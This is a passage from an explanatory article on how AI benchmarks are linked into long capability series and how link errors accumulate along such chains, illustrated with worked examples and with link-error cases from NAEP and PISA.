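# Error accumulation along long chains of linked AI benchmarks

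## How AI benchmarks are joined into one long series

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, on which researchers score AI models, usually by the percentage of tasks a model solves. Within a few years, models can solve nearly all the tasks in most benchmarks, so anyone who wants a longer record of AI progress has to join old benchmarks to new ones, using models scored on both. Each join has some error, and a comparison between two distant years includes the error from every join between them. How far back such a record can support a conclusion depends on how fast these errors add up.

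Benchmarks have to be joined because scores on each one are limited to between 0% and 100%. A model from 2019 scores near zero on a test written in 2026, and a 2026 model scores near the maximum on a test from 2019, so either test can show which model is better but not by how much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example at each extreme. OpenAI's early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. OpenAI's later reasoning models o1 and o3 would both probably come close to full marks on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, although o3 is the stronger model.

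A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close together near the top and differ by no more than noise. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the leading models' scores on 60 text benchmarks with the noise expected from a test of each size. Nearly half of the benchmarks were saturated, and older ones were saturated more often. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the evaluation group METR, describes saturation as the worst defect of benchmarks for tracking progress. It gives the example of GPT-2 and Claude 3.7, which are too far apart to compare meaningfully.

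### The scoring formula

Ho and colleagues, who work at the research group Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, get around the problem by placing models and benchmarks together on a single numerical scale, here called the capability scale. Their formula for the score of one model on one benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Its graph is an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 50% and flattens near 0% and 100%. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. The slope α sets how abruptly the score climbs as capability passes difficulty. The curve is steep for a benchmark whose tasks are about equally hard and shallow for one that mixes easy and hard tasks.

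Ho and colleagues estimated the capability of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1.60. On a hypothetical benchmark with D = 2.0 and α = 4, the formula gives it a score of σ(4 × (1.60 − 2.0)) = σ(−1.6), or about 17%. Their estimates for o1 and GPT-5, both at the high setting, are 2.28 and 2.65. Those models would score 75% and 93% on the same benchmark.

The same formula also runs backwards, from an observed score p to a capability:

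C = D + ln(p/(1 − p))/α

Nobody knows C, D or α beforehand, so Ho and colleagues use a fitting program to search for the values that best reproduce a table of known scores.

Ho and colleagues assume an S-shaped curve, but the exact shape doesn't seem to matter much, since a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted the scores about equally well. Using one number to represent everything a model can do is a stronger assumption. They made it for simplicity, and they report cases where it fails. Several Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability implies, and worse on one that involves images.

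The scale's zero point and unit are set by convention because the data cannot determine them. Only the difference C − D enters the formula, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues give WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, a regularly updated series built on the same method, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), fits a similar formula to individual tasks, without a separate slope, and makes 200 points equal to a threefold rise in the odds of solving a task.

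Numbers from these scales are not interchangeable, but the choice of scale does not distort comparisons within it. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, the best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

### The range of one benchmark

On the flat parts of the curve, a small change in score corresponds to a large change in capability. With α = 4, going from 50% to 51% takes 0.01 units, or about a week of progress at 0.55 units a year. Going from 98% to 99% takes 0.18 units, or nearly four months. On a 100-question test, one lucky guess adds one point, which near the top of the curve raises the capability estimate by months of progress.

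Real tests often measure ability less well near the lowest and highest scores than the formula implies. Epoch AI points out that random guessing earns about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, so the usable part of the curve starts there rather than at zero. Mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

A common working rule is to trust scores between 5% and 95%. Ho and colleagues kept only such scores in their simulations, and Epoch AI asks for at least two of them, after correcting for guessing, before it rates a model in a single domain such as mathematics. The rule translates directly into a range of capability. At 95% the odds of success are 19 to 1, so the model stands ln(19)/α above the difficulty of the benchmark. At 5% it stands the same distance below. The full range is

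2 ln(19)/α, or about 5.9/α

With α = 4 this comes to about 1.5 units. At 0.55 units a year, the frontier crosses it in 2.7 years, with a range of 2.2 to 3.3 years based on the confidence interval for that rate. The benchmark lasts 16 months if the slope α is 8 and more than five years if it is 2. A designer can therefore make a test last longer by including both easy and hard tasks, but it will measure any one level less precisely.

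### Links and chains

A test with a useful range of under three years cannot be used to compare models from 2019 directly with models from 2026. Giving every model every test would not help, because models outside a test's range mostly score near 0% or 100%. The comparison therefore has to be made in steps, through a chain of linked tests.

A *link* is a connection between two benchmarks, estimated from the models with scores on both, called the *overlapping models*. A *chain* is a sequence of links that joins two benchmarks with few or no models in common. Exam designers have long linked tests in a similar way, and *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) borrows their term "common persons" for models that take several parts of a test and so connect them. Exam designers can also link tests by reusing questions. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) does this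 with AI models, carrying its scale from one half-year to the next by holding each question's difficulty fixed. When the old and new benchmarks share no questions, only the overlapping models can carry the scale from one to the other.

The ranges of two linked benchmarks must also overlap, because a model is useful for linking them only if it scores between 5% and 95% on both. Each new benchmark therefore extends the series by less than its full range. If successive benchmarks with α = 4 share a third of their range, each one adds about 1.0 unit instead of 1.5, or 1.8 years of progress instead of 2.7. With a larger overlap, more models can be used for each link, but the series needs more links to cover the same period.

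The arithmetic of a chain can be done by hand, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose there are three benchmarks, A, B and C, each harder than the one before and each with a slope of 4. Model A was tested only on benchmark A and scored 60%. Model C, which is some years newer, was tested only on benchmark C and scored 70%.

Let the difficulty of benchmark A be zero. The inverse formula then puts model A's capability at ln(0.60/0.40)/4 = 0.10. An overlapping model scored 90% on benchmark A and 20% on benchmark B, which puts its capability 0.55 units above the difficulty of A and 0.35 units below the difficulty of B. The first link therefore makes B 0.55 + 0.35 = 0.90 units harder than A. A second overlapping model scored 85% on B and 15% on benchmark C, which by the same reasoning makes C 0.87 units harder than B.

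Model C scored 70% on benchmark C, which places it 0.21 units above that benchmark's difficulty. This puts it at 0.90 + 0.87 + 0.21 = 1.98, about 1.9 units above model A. At 0.55 units a year, that gap is nearly three and a half years of progress, more than any one of the three benchmarks could have measured. The formula predicts that model C would have scored 99.96% on benchmark A, and that model A would have scored about 0.1% on benchmark C.

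The scores that Epoch AI published with its index include a real chain of this kind. No model in that table has a score on both GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and FrontierMath. OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of an American mathematics competition, lies between them in difficulty. Dozens of models have scores on both OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath, but only five have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. Those five scored between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and between 1% and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. By the 5%–95% rule, only one of them, GPT-4o mini, is informative on both. A series built from these three benchmarks alone would therefore depend on a single model. The index does not, because it fits all its benchmarks together and other tests supply other connections.

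Linked benchmarks often have few models in common. Ho and colleagues analysed 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which could have produced 6,802 scores, but the dataset holds 1,324, about a fifth. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tested two links, both with very few overlapping models. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, shared six with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's Time Horizon, which rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, shared seven. Such overlap usually depends on which tests people happened to run. Costa argues that it should be planned, and that when a benchmark changes, its makers should run a panel of models chosen to span the old range of scores and to come from different model families.

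### The error of a link and the error of a score

Four things can falsify the estimated gap between model A and model C: the score of each model and the two links between their benchmarks. In symbols,

estimated gap = true gap + e(AB) + e(BC) + s(C) − s(A)

where e(AB) and e(BC) are the errors of the links, and s(A) and s(C) are the errors in placing each model relative to its own benchmark. Both link errors are in the sum even though neither model had any part in estimating the links. If the first link is 0.10 units too large and the second 0.05 too large, the gap comes out 0.15 units too wide, about three months of progress, however carefully anyone tested the two models.

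An error in a model's score affects only that model. If model C scores 70% by luck when it should have scored 66%, it is placed 0.05 units too high and no other model moves. But if the link from benchmark A to benchmark B is 0.05 units too large, benchmark B moves up by 0.05. Benchmark C, whose position depends on B, moves up by the same amount, as does every model that either benchmark places on the scale, including models not yet released. An error that moves everything beyond a link up or down by the same amount is called a *shift error*.

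A shift error at a link affects only comparisons between models on opposite sides of it. Two recent models that were both tested on benchmark C keep their order and distance, so the recent part of the series looks sound. Averaging does not remove the error, because the mean score of fifty recent models is off by the same 0.05 as each score. Setting the zero at the old end of the series puts the error in the new models' scores, and setting it at the new end puts it in the old models' scores, but the gap between old and new models is wrong by the same amount either way.

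Large school surveys make this distinction in their published margins of error. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, reports results from different years on a common scale and treats the link between years as a separate source of uncertainty, called link error. In the OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019), the link error is the same for a score of 400 as for a score of 600. It cancels out in comparisons within one year, such as the gap between girls and boys. The OECD calculates the standard error of a change in a country's average between two years by squaring the link error and the standard error of each average, adding the squares and taking the square root.

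The same calculation works for AI models. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two models sit on opposite sides of one link. Each model's position has a standard error of 0.05 units, and the link has a standard error of 0.10. The standard error of the gap between the models is then √(0.05² + 0.05² + 0.10²), or 0.12. Testing both models on an unlimited number of questions would reduce it to 0.10, and only a more precise link could reduce it further.

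## What can go wrong in a single link

The link error of 0.10 units in the last example was an assumption. The error of a real link depends on which models connect the two benchmarks and how people ran the tests.

### Shift, unit and systematic errors

Besides shifting everything beyond it, a link can introduce a *unit error*, in which the unit on the new benchmark is the wrong size. This stretches or shrinks every distance beyond the link by the same factor, as a ruler does when its marks are too close together or too far apart.

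Suppose the true scores of three new models, P, Q and R, are 10, 20 and 30 points above the level where a link joins the old benchmark to the new one. These points are the same size as those on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distance above the link | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| With a shift error of +2 points | 12 | 22 | 32 |
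| With a unit error of +10% | 11 | 22 | 33 |

The shift error leaves the gap between P and R at 20 points. The unit error widens the gap to 22, so it distorts comparisons among the new models as well as comparisons with old ones. It also makes progress after the link look 10% faster than it was. The unit error grows with distance, from 1 point for P to 3 for R. Neither error changes the order of the models, so a ranking that looks right is poor evidence that a link is accurate.

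A *systematic error* is one that tends to have the same sign at each link and so does not average out. It can be either a shift or a unit error. Researchers cannot recognise one from the numbers at a single link. If they rebuilt the link with other models, chosen and tested in the same way, a systematic error would usually return with the same sign, while a chance error would sometimes be too high and sometimes too low. Adding more models of the same sort therefore shrinks only the chance error.

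### The size of the shift error

In the simplest kind of link, the unit is the same on both sides and each overlapping model supplies its own estimate of how much harder benchmark B is than benchmark A. In the earlier three-benchmark example a single model, with 90% on A and 20% on B, put the gap at 0.90 units. Another model would have given a different figure, because no model is exactly as good on one test as its score on the other implies. For model number i,

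dᵢ = d + xᵢ

where d is the true gap in difficulty, dᵢ is the model's estimate of it, and xᵢ is the model's individual deviation. Averaging the estimates of n models gives d plus the average deviation, and that average deviation is the shift error.

Suppose the deviations are independent and centre on zero with a standard deviation, or spread, of s. Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of n deviations has a variance of ns². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves s²/n. The typical size of the shift error is the square root of that:

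s/√n

With a spread of 6 points and 9 overlapping models, the shift error is 6/√9 = 2 points, a tenth of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Reducing the error to 1 point would require 36 overlapping models. Costa tested two links, one with 6 overlapping models and the other with 7.

Real deviations are sizable. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models, using a set of benchmarks in which every pair had at least five models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a link between similar tests should have a smaller s. These correlations probably overstate the agreement among the overlapping models in a link, because those models are usually much closer in ability than the full range a benchmark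 covers. METR's Time Horizon scores, for example, run from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to 2025's Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any test will rank models that far apart in the same order.

### Related models

The formula s/√n assumes that each model's deviation is independent of the others'. But models from one developer, or trained on similar data, are likely to deviate in the same direction. A possible example is the Claude models that did better at coding and worse with images than their overall capability implied. Google's Gemini models tended to deviate the other way, which Ho and colleagues regard as weak evidence that the two developers optimise for different things. If so, linking a general test to a coding test mostly through Claude models would make the coding test look too easy, and adding a tenth Claude model would mostly repeat the error of the first nine.

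If every pair of deviations has a correlation of ρ, each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds ρs² to the variance of the sum. The shift error becomes

(s/√n) × √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With the same spread of 6 points, the same 9 models and a correlation of 0.25, the error is 2 × √3, or about 3.5 points, the same as for three independent models. Adding more correlated models soon helps very little, because the error approaches s√ρ, which is 3 points here. With a hundred models, it would still be just over 3 points.

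Choosing models from different developers can reduce this error. If the correlation of 0.25 holds only between models from the same developer, then taking three models from each of three developers gives an error of about 2.4 points, which removes most of the increase above 2. This is why Costa advises drawing the linking panel from different model families.

Correlation is also hard to notice, because a deviation that the models share shifts their estimates together without widening the spread. In the example, the nine estimates of the gap would typically have a spread of 5.2 points instead of 6. An analyst who put that figure into s/√n would report an error of 1.7 points, half the true error.

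### Why longer tests do not help much

Part of a model's deviation is luck with the particular questions on each test. The rest is a real difference in how good the model is at the two kinds of task. More questions of the same kind reduce the effect of luck, but they only measure the real difference more precisely. A model trained heavily on programming will do unusually well on a coding test whether the test has a hundred questions or ten thousand.

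Suppose luck contributes 2 points to the 6-point spread and real differences contribute 5.7 (their squares add, so 2² + 5.7² ≈ 6²). With nine independent models, the link error is 2.00 points. Doubling the length of both tests would cut it to 1.94, and an unlimited number of questions would cut it to 1.89. Doubling the number of models instead would cut it to 1.41.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, contrast links between school tests with the conversion from Fahrenheit to Celsius, which is exact. Tests of the same general subject may emphasise different parts of it, and even when their content and format match perfectly, any link between them is an estimate with some error.

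### Causes particular to AI

Exam designers can protect a link against error by controlling who takes which test. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) lists the standard designs, including one in which a single group takes both tests and another in which two random samples from the same population each take one of the tests. The models shared by two AI benchmarks resemble the single group, but nobody samples them from a defined population. They are whichever models somebody ran on both benchmarks, under conditions that person chose.

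Those conditions include the prompt, the tools a model may use and the inference budget (the amount of computation it may spend on a task). Much of the data used by Ho and colleagues comes from outside sources, which generally do not use the same scaffold (the software around a model that supplies its prompts and tools) for every model on a benchmark. Such differences increase the spread s if they vary haphazardly from model to model, but they cause more error if they all go in one direction. Suppose the overlapping models took benchmark B with a large budget that raised their results by 5 points, and later models took it with a small one. B will look 5 points easier than it was for the later models, which will all come out 5 points too low. If instead the overlapping models had no tools and the later ones did, the later ones will come out too high. Tools do not distort the link if every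 model that takes B has them and gains equally from them, because they then just make B easier.

Selective reporting can make the error in a link much larger than the estimated error. If developers publish a score on benchmark B only when their model did better there than its score on A implied, all the published deviations point the same way. If deviations follow a bell curve with a spread of 6 points, the published half averages 4.8 points in the models' favour. This makes B look 4.8 points too easy, so every model beyond the link is rated 4.8 points too low. The published deviations also vary less than the full set would. Their spread is only 3.6 points, so with nine models the formula would give an error of 1.2 points. Real selection is presumably less strict, but Epoch AI warns that selection affects which models have scores on which benchmarks. Adding models does not remove the bias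 if developers select them in the same way.

Training aimed at one of the two tests biases the link, in a direction that depends on which test it was. Suppose the overlapping models were trained on material close to benchmark A, which raised their apparent capability there by 3 points but made them no better at anything else. On B they perform at their true level, and the drop is counted as extra difficulty, so B and every later model placed by it end up 3 points too high. Training aimed at B would have the opposite effect. Developers have usually had longer to prepare for the older test, so the upward error may well recur at link after link.

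Scores near the floor or ceiling of a test cause large, lopsided errors. Suppose a model should get 2 questions right out of 100 on a new benchmark with a slope of 4. If it gets only 1, the inverse formula makes the benchmark look 0.18 units harder. If it gets 3, the benchmark looks only 0.10 units easier. If it gets none, the formula gives an infinite difficulty. Good and bad luck therefore don't cancel out, and the benchmark tends to look too hard. Ho and colleagues use a fitting method that avoids infinite values, but they still think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks somewhat, because few models had yet done well on the newest ones.

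The same asymmetry near the ceiling of the old test exaggerates how far the overlapping models are above that test's level. A model that scores 98% on the old test and 2% on the new one therefore tends to widen the estimated gap between the tests at both ends. Lucky guesses on the new test and mistakes in the old test's answer key shrink the estimated gap unless the analyst corrects for them, but there is no reason to expect the shrinking to cancel the widening.

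### The 1986 reading anomaly

The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests national samples of pupils and tracks their results over time. In 1986 it produced a link error so large that its own staff refused to believe the results. Reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds had dropped sharply since 1984, and the average for 17-year-olds had fallen by an estimated two years' worth of growth.

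Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that the staff had several reasons for suspicion. Thirteen-year-olds showed no such drop in reading, and results in the other subjects looked normal. Test publishers and state officials had seen no similar decline on their own tests. NAEP delayed its report on reading trends and looked for a cause. It considered several possibilities, including the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which had happened on a day of testing.

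In the technical report *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out that changes to the assessment itself, singly or in combination, had lowered the scores, and they could not estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data.

*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) describes the findings of a separate panel of 15 experts appointed by the Education Department. Testing took place 22 days earlier in 1986 than in 1984, and pupils had to answer more questions about their backgrounds. The gap between strong and weak pupils was also much wider than before, and the panel suggested that the changes had hurt the weaker ones. It also thought the 1984 scores might have been unusually high. One member, the reading specialist Jeanne Chall, dissented,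 arguing that the decline was real and that the move away from phonics in the early grades might have harmed weak readers. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula do not change that fast.

To settle the matter, NAEP gave pupils both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test in 1988, so that a difference between versions could not come from a change in the nation's reading. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) published the analysis in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. Rothman (1990), in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, reports that it found only a slight decline in reading between 1984 and 1986, at all three ages, and a return to the 1984 level by 1988. Most of the original drop was therefore an error in the link. The quick recovery also counts against Chall's explanation, since a harmful change in teaching is unlikely to have reversed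 itself in two years.

The probable cause was that NAEP had asked the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. A question's position, the material around it and the time allowed can all change even when its wording stays the same, and the 1986 link was valid only if such changes did not affect the results. The researchers advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," though they still did not fully understand the results. NAEP never used the 1986 scores in its reading trend.

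NAEP took the advice literally and split into two programmes, as Kolen recounts in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*. The main assessment can change with the curriculum, while a separate long-term assessment keeps the same booklets and procedures every round. *Context Effects*, a page of NAEP's technical documentation, explains that questions now stay together in fixed blocks. It also says that linking through equivalent random samples of pupils, when these are available, is preferable to linking through shared questions, which requires assuming that a question measures exactly the same thing in both settings.

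Smaller changes can matter too. Buros, a testing centre, reviewed Florida's third-grade scores for 2006 and found only one known factor that could explain that year's difference. That factor was the position of the anchor items, the repeated questions that tie one year's test to another's.

Keeping everything fixed doesn't fully protect a link either. Kolen describes an acid rain question that NAEP used in four science assessments between 1978 and 1988. The question became easier, presumably because the news media covered acid rain more and not because pupils knew more science. A benchmark question can similarly become easier once its answer spreads across the web and into training data.

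The 1988 experiment is easy to copy with AI models. An evaluator who changes a prompt, tool or time limit can run the same models under the old and new conditions and measure the difference, provided the older models are still available. Without this comparison, the effect of the change becomes part of the link and looks like a change in capability.

### Link errors in PISA

NAEP discovered its error after the fact, whereas PISA routinely allows for link error. In *An Examination of the Linking Error Currently Used in PISA*, Robitzsch and Lüdtke describe link error as a measure of how much an estimated trend varies with the choice of questions.

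PISA's rounds are linked by shared questions, so the link error comes from deviations in questions instead of models. From one round to the next, some questions become a little harder relative to the rest and others a little easier. If those changes are independent, the same √n formula applies, with n as the number of shared questions. With an invented spread of 20 points on the PISA scale and 50 shared questions, the link error would be 20/√50, or 2.8 points. Testing more pupils would not reduce this error, just as adding questions does not remove the error in a link that depends on overlapping models.

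An error of that size would have mattered for most of PISA's history. Up to 2018, according to the OECD, the average across its member countries never moved by more than 4 points in mathematics or 5 in reading between consecutive rounds. A change of 4 points is statistically significant at the usual 95% level only if its standard error is about 2 points or less. Averaging over many countries does not reduce the link error, because they all share it. The fall in mathematics between 2018 and 2022 was much larger, at almost 15 points, and the standard error would have to exceed 7 points for chance to be a plausible explanation.

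The link error affects a comparison between years because only the later score depends on the link. It cancels in a comparison between two countries in the same year, or between two AI models that both took the new benchmark, because both scores contain the same error.

Link error also cancels when two trends that share the link are compared. The OECD reports that between 2015 and 2025, reading scores fell by 28 points across its member countries and by 16 points among the other participants. Both figures include the error of the link between 2015 and 2025, so it cancels out of the 12-point difference between them.

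The same holds for comparisons of two AI developers' progress. Suppose one developer's models appear to have gained 30 points across a link and another's 22. If the link is 2 points too high, the true gains are 28 and 20, but the first developer has still gained 8 points more. A unit error would not cancel, because it would stretch every difference beyond the link, including this one.

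## Why independent link errors grow like a random walk

The worked examples so far used one or two links, but a series from 2019 to 2026 needs about four. This assumes 1.8 years per link, the earlier figure for benchmarks that share a third of their range.

Call the shift errors of k links e₁, e₂ and so on up to eₖ. A comparison between a model before the first link and a model after the last contains their sum:

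E = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ

With two links, the square of the sum is

(e₁ + e₂)² = e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂

Imagine that someone rebuilds both links many times, each time with a fresh set of overlapping models, and averages each term. If the errors centre on zero and have a standard deviation of σ, the first two terms average σ² each. The product e₁e₂ is positive when both links err in the same direction and negative when they err in opposite directions. If the errors are independent, these cases balance and the product averages zero. The variance of the sum is therefore 2σ². A third link adds another σ² by the same argument, because its error is independent of the first two. After k links the variance is kσ², and the typical size of the error is the square root of that:

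σ√k

A random walk is a running total of independent random steps. Its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a chain of four links has twice the typical error of one link, and a chain of sixteen has four times.

Independent link errors partly cancel when they fall in opposite directions, so their combined standard error is smaller than the sum of their standard errors. In an example from the OECD's *PISA Data Analysis Manual* (2009), the mathematics averages of Germany and Belgium have independent standard errors of 3.3 and 2.3 points. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 4.0 points, compared with a sum of 5.6.

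A simulation in *IRT Methods for Chain and Multiple Equating* (Battauz, 2011) can be used to check the √k rule. It used four tests of 30 questions, and every pair of tests shared five questions except the first and last. Battauz generated students' answers 100 times and each time estimated the shift between tests along several routes. The standard deviation of the estimate averaged 0.078 for routes with one link, 0.106 for two and 0.129 for three. Starting from 0.078, the √k rule predicts 0.110 for two links and 0.135 for three, while straight addition predicts 0.156 and 0.234.

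### A chain of ten links

Most of the calculations from here on use one invented chain of ten links, with true progress of 10 points per link. Each link has an independent shift error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the error found earlier for nine independent models with a spread of 6 points. Points are again on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Links crossed | True progress | Standard error | Error as a share of progress |
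|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.0 | 20% |
| 2 | 20 | 2.8 | 14% |
| 4 | 40 | 4.0 | 10% |
| 7 | 70 | 5.3 | 8% |
| 10 | 100 | 6.3 | 6% |

Over the whole chain, true progress is 100 points, and the estimated total has a standard error of 6.3. If the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of such chains would give a total between about 88 and 112.

The last column falls because progress grows in proportion to the number of links, while the error grows only with the square root of that number. A long chain therefore measures the average pace of progress more precisely than a short one. Ten links give an average of 10 points per link with a standard error of 0.63, compared with a standard error of 2 for a single link. But the estimated distance between one old model and one new model becomes less certain with every link between them.

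The errors in the two models' own scores contribute the same amount however long the chain is. If each is 3 points, together they contribute √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points, to any comparison. The accumulated link error is smaller than this for chains of up to four links and larger for longer chains. Over ten links, the score and link errors combine to give a standard error of 7.6 points.

Exam designers make a similar comparison when they study *equating*, which means making scores on different versions of an exam, called forms, interchangeable. In *Accumulative Equating Error after a Chain of Linear Equatings*, Guo (2010) derives a recursive formula for the standard error that builds up over a series of equatings. An analyst can use it to update the accumulated error after each new equating, with only summary statistics from past exams. In the ten-link chain, the update adds σ² = 4 to the variance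 for each new link. Guo warns that after many equatings the accumulated error may no longer be negligible compared with the ordinary measurement error in a score.

Link error matters much sooner for averages than for individuals, because averaging removes most of the other error. Monseur and Berezner (2007), in *The Computation of Equating Errors in International Surveys in Education*, cite a study of NAEP data by Sheehan and Mislevy. Allowing for link error raised the standard error of a change by about 2% for individuals and by about 200% for groups. A fall in nine-year-olds' average reading score was three standard errors when the researchers ignored link error and one when they included it. The average score of many AI models is like the group average here, and so is a single model's score on thousands of questions.

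### Random steps can look like a trend

The 6.3-point error describes how much the totals of many such chains would vary. An analyst has only one chain, and its errors can be hard to see. Suppose that each link in the ten-link chain errs by exactly 2 points, with a coin toss deciding the direction. One possible run is up, up, down, up, up, up, down, up, up, down. The measured totals after each link are then

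12, 24, 32, 44, 56, 68, 76, 88, 100, 108

These values lie close to a straight line, and an analyst could not tell from them that the last one is off by 8 points. Fitting a line to them by ordinary regression, starting from 0, gives a slope of 10.9 points per link with a reported standard error of 0.12. The actual standard error of such a slope is 0.67, more than five times as large. An analyst who relied on the reported figure would wrongly rule out the true slope of 10, because it would appear to be seven standard errors away.

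Ordinary regression treats the error of each point as unrelated to the others, which is wrong for a chain. The ninth and tenth totals share the errors of nine links, so their errors have a correlation of √(9/10), or about 0.95. Neighbouring points can therefore be wrong by nearly the same amount and still lie close to the fitted line. The scatter around the line reflects the small errors of single links but does not show most of the accumulated error.

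The accumulated error also tends to stay on one side of zero for a long time. If a coin toss decides the direction of each link's error, the measured total in a ten-link chain has a 49% chance of never crossing the true value. A series that runs too high from start to finish is therefore weak evidence of a systematic error. The chance that all ten links err in the same direction, so that their errors add up to the full 20 points, is only 2 in 1,024.

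Ho and colleagues found that their estimates of AI capability rise linearly over time, even though their method doesn't use dates. In the ten-link chain, random errors of 2 points could hardly produce a rise of 100 points alone, so a steady climb on that scale would be good evidence of real progress, but much weaker evidence that the estimated rate of progress is right.

### Links of unequal quality

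Real links differ in precision. The variances still add if the errors are independent, so the general formula is

√(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₖ²)

Independent errors add as squares, so the worst links contribute most of the total. Suppose nine links in a ten-link chain have the usual error of 2 points, but the tenth depends on a single overlapping model. With a spread of 6 points between models, that link's error is 6 points, and the error of the whole chain rises from 6.3 to 8.5. Halving the error of the other nine links would reduce the chain's error only to 6.7, while adding eight more independent models to the weak link would reduce it to 6.3.

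Battauz's real data show the effect of unequal links. They come from five forms of a mathematics exam for Italian high-school students, with 202 to 513 students taking each form. The first form had direct links to two others, and the estimated shifts had standard errors of 0.13 and 0.15. For the same two pairs of forms, routes with three links had standard errors of 0.36 and 0.37. These are two to three times the errors of the direct links, whereas three equally precise, independent links would give √3, or about 1.7, times the error of one. The longer routes probably passed through weaker links.

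The calculation also depends on a realistic error for each link, which is easy to understate, as Monseur and Berezner show using PISA. PISA linked its 2000 and 2003 reading tests with 28 shared questions, and treating those questions as independent gave a link error of 3.75 points. But the questions came in eight groups, each about a common text, and questions about the same text tended to become easier or harder together. Allowing for this raises the error to about 5.7 points. If an analyst understated every link in the ten-link chain by a similar factor, using 2 points per link when the true error was 3, the error of the whole chain would be 9.5 points instead of 6.3, and adding more links would not correct the mistake.

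### When neighbouring links are related

Independence between links is also an assumption, and it may not hold, because the link from benchmark A to benchmark B and the link from B to benchmark C both use scores on B. The same is true of exams. In Battauz's formulas, the estimated difficulties of the questions on a middle form affect the links on both sides of it.

If the errors of neighbouring links have a correlation of r, the product e₁e₂ no longer averages zero. It averages rσ², and the square of the sum contains it twice. A chain of k links has k − 1 neighbouring pairs, so if more distant links are independent, the variance becomes

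kσ² + 2(k − 1)rσ²

For the ten-link chain, the first term is 40. The second term adds 21.6 when r = 0.3, giving a standard error of about 7.8 points, and subtracts 21.6 when r = −0.3, giving about 4.3 points.

The errors in two adjacent links are negatively correlated when the same chance deviation in scores on B affects both. Suppose the overlapping models in both links happen to score 1 point higher on B than their ability warrants. B then looks 1 point too easy compared with A, so the first link comes out 1 point too small. C looks 1 point too hard compared with B, so the second link comes out 1 point too large. The two errors cancel in the distance from A to C. This is most likely when both links use the same models, or models from the same developer.

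In the extreme case, r is −0.5 and the ten-link variance is 40 − 36 = 4, so the error is 2 points, the same as for a single link. The chance deviations on the middle benchmarks all cancel, leaving only those on the first and last. This would require the same models, or models with the same deviations, all along the chain. If the same models had informative scores on every benchmark, a chain would be unnecessary, so in practice the cancellation is likely to be partial.

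Errors in successive links can be positively correlated when the content of the benchmarks keeps shifting in one direction. Suppose A is a general test, B contains more programming and C is mostly programming, and both links rely on models that are unusually good at programming. B then looks too easy compared with A, and C looks too easy compared with B, so both links are too small. A recurring difference in testing conditions could have a similar effect, for example if the overlapping models at each link get a larger inference budget than later models.

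These errors need not have the same sign along the whole chain. For example, links in a later stretch would be too large if that stretch moved towards mathematics and relied on models that are weak at it. As long as only neighbouring links are correlated, the error of a long chain still grows with √k. It is about 1.26 times the error for independent links when the correlation between neighbours is r = 0.3, and about 0.63 times when r = −0.3. An error that runs in one direction along the whole chain grows faster than √k.

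Correlations of this kind can be large enough to matter. The OECD's manual compares German girls and boys on PISA's index of the jobs that pupils expect to have. The standard error was 0.57 for the girls' average and 0.69 for the boys'. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 0.90, but it was actually 0.70. Girls and boys mostly came from the same schools, so a sample of schools with unusually ambitious pupils would raise both averages, and much of the error cancelled in the difference. The same correlation would have made the standard error of a sum larger than 0.90.

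The OECD also has to allow for correlated link errors when it fits a trend through several PISA rounds, so it uses the covariances between the errors as well as their sizes. The builders of an AI capability series could estimate r by leaving out one developer's models at a time and recording whether neighbouring links move together or in opposite directions.

### Accumulated error in real exams

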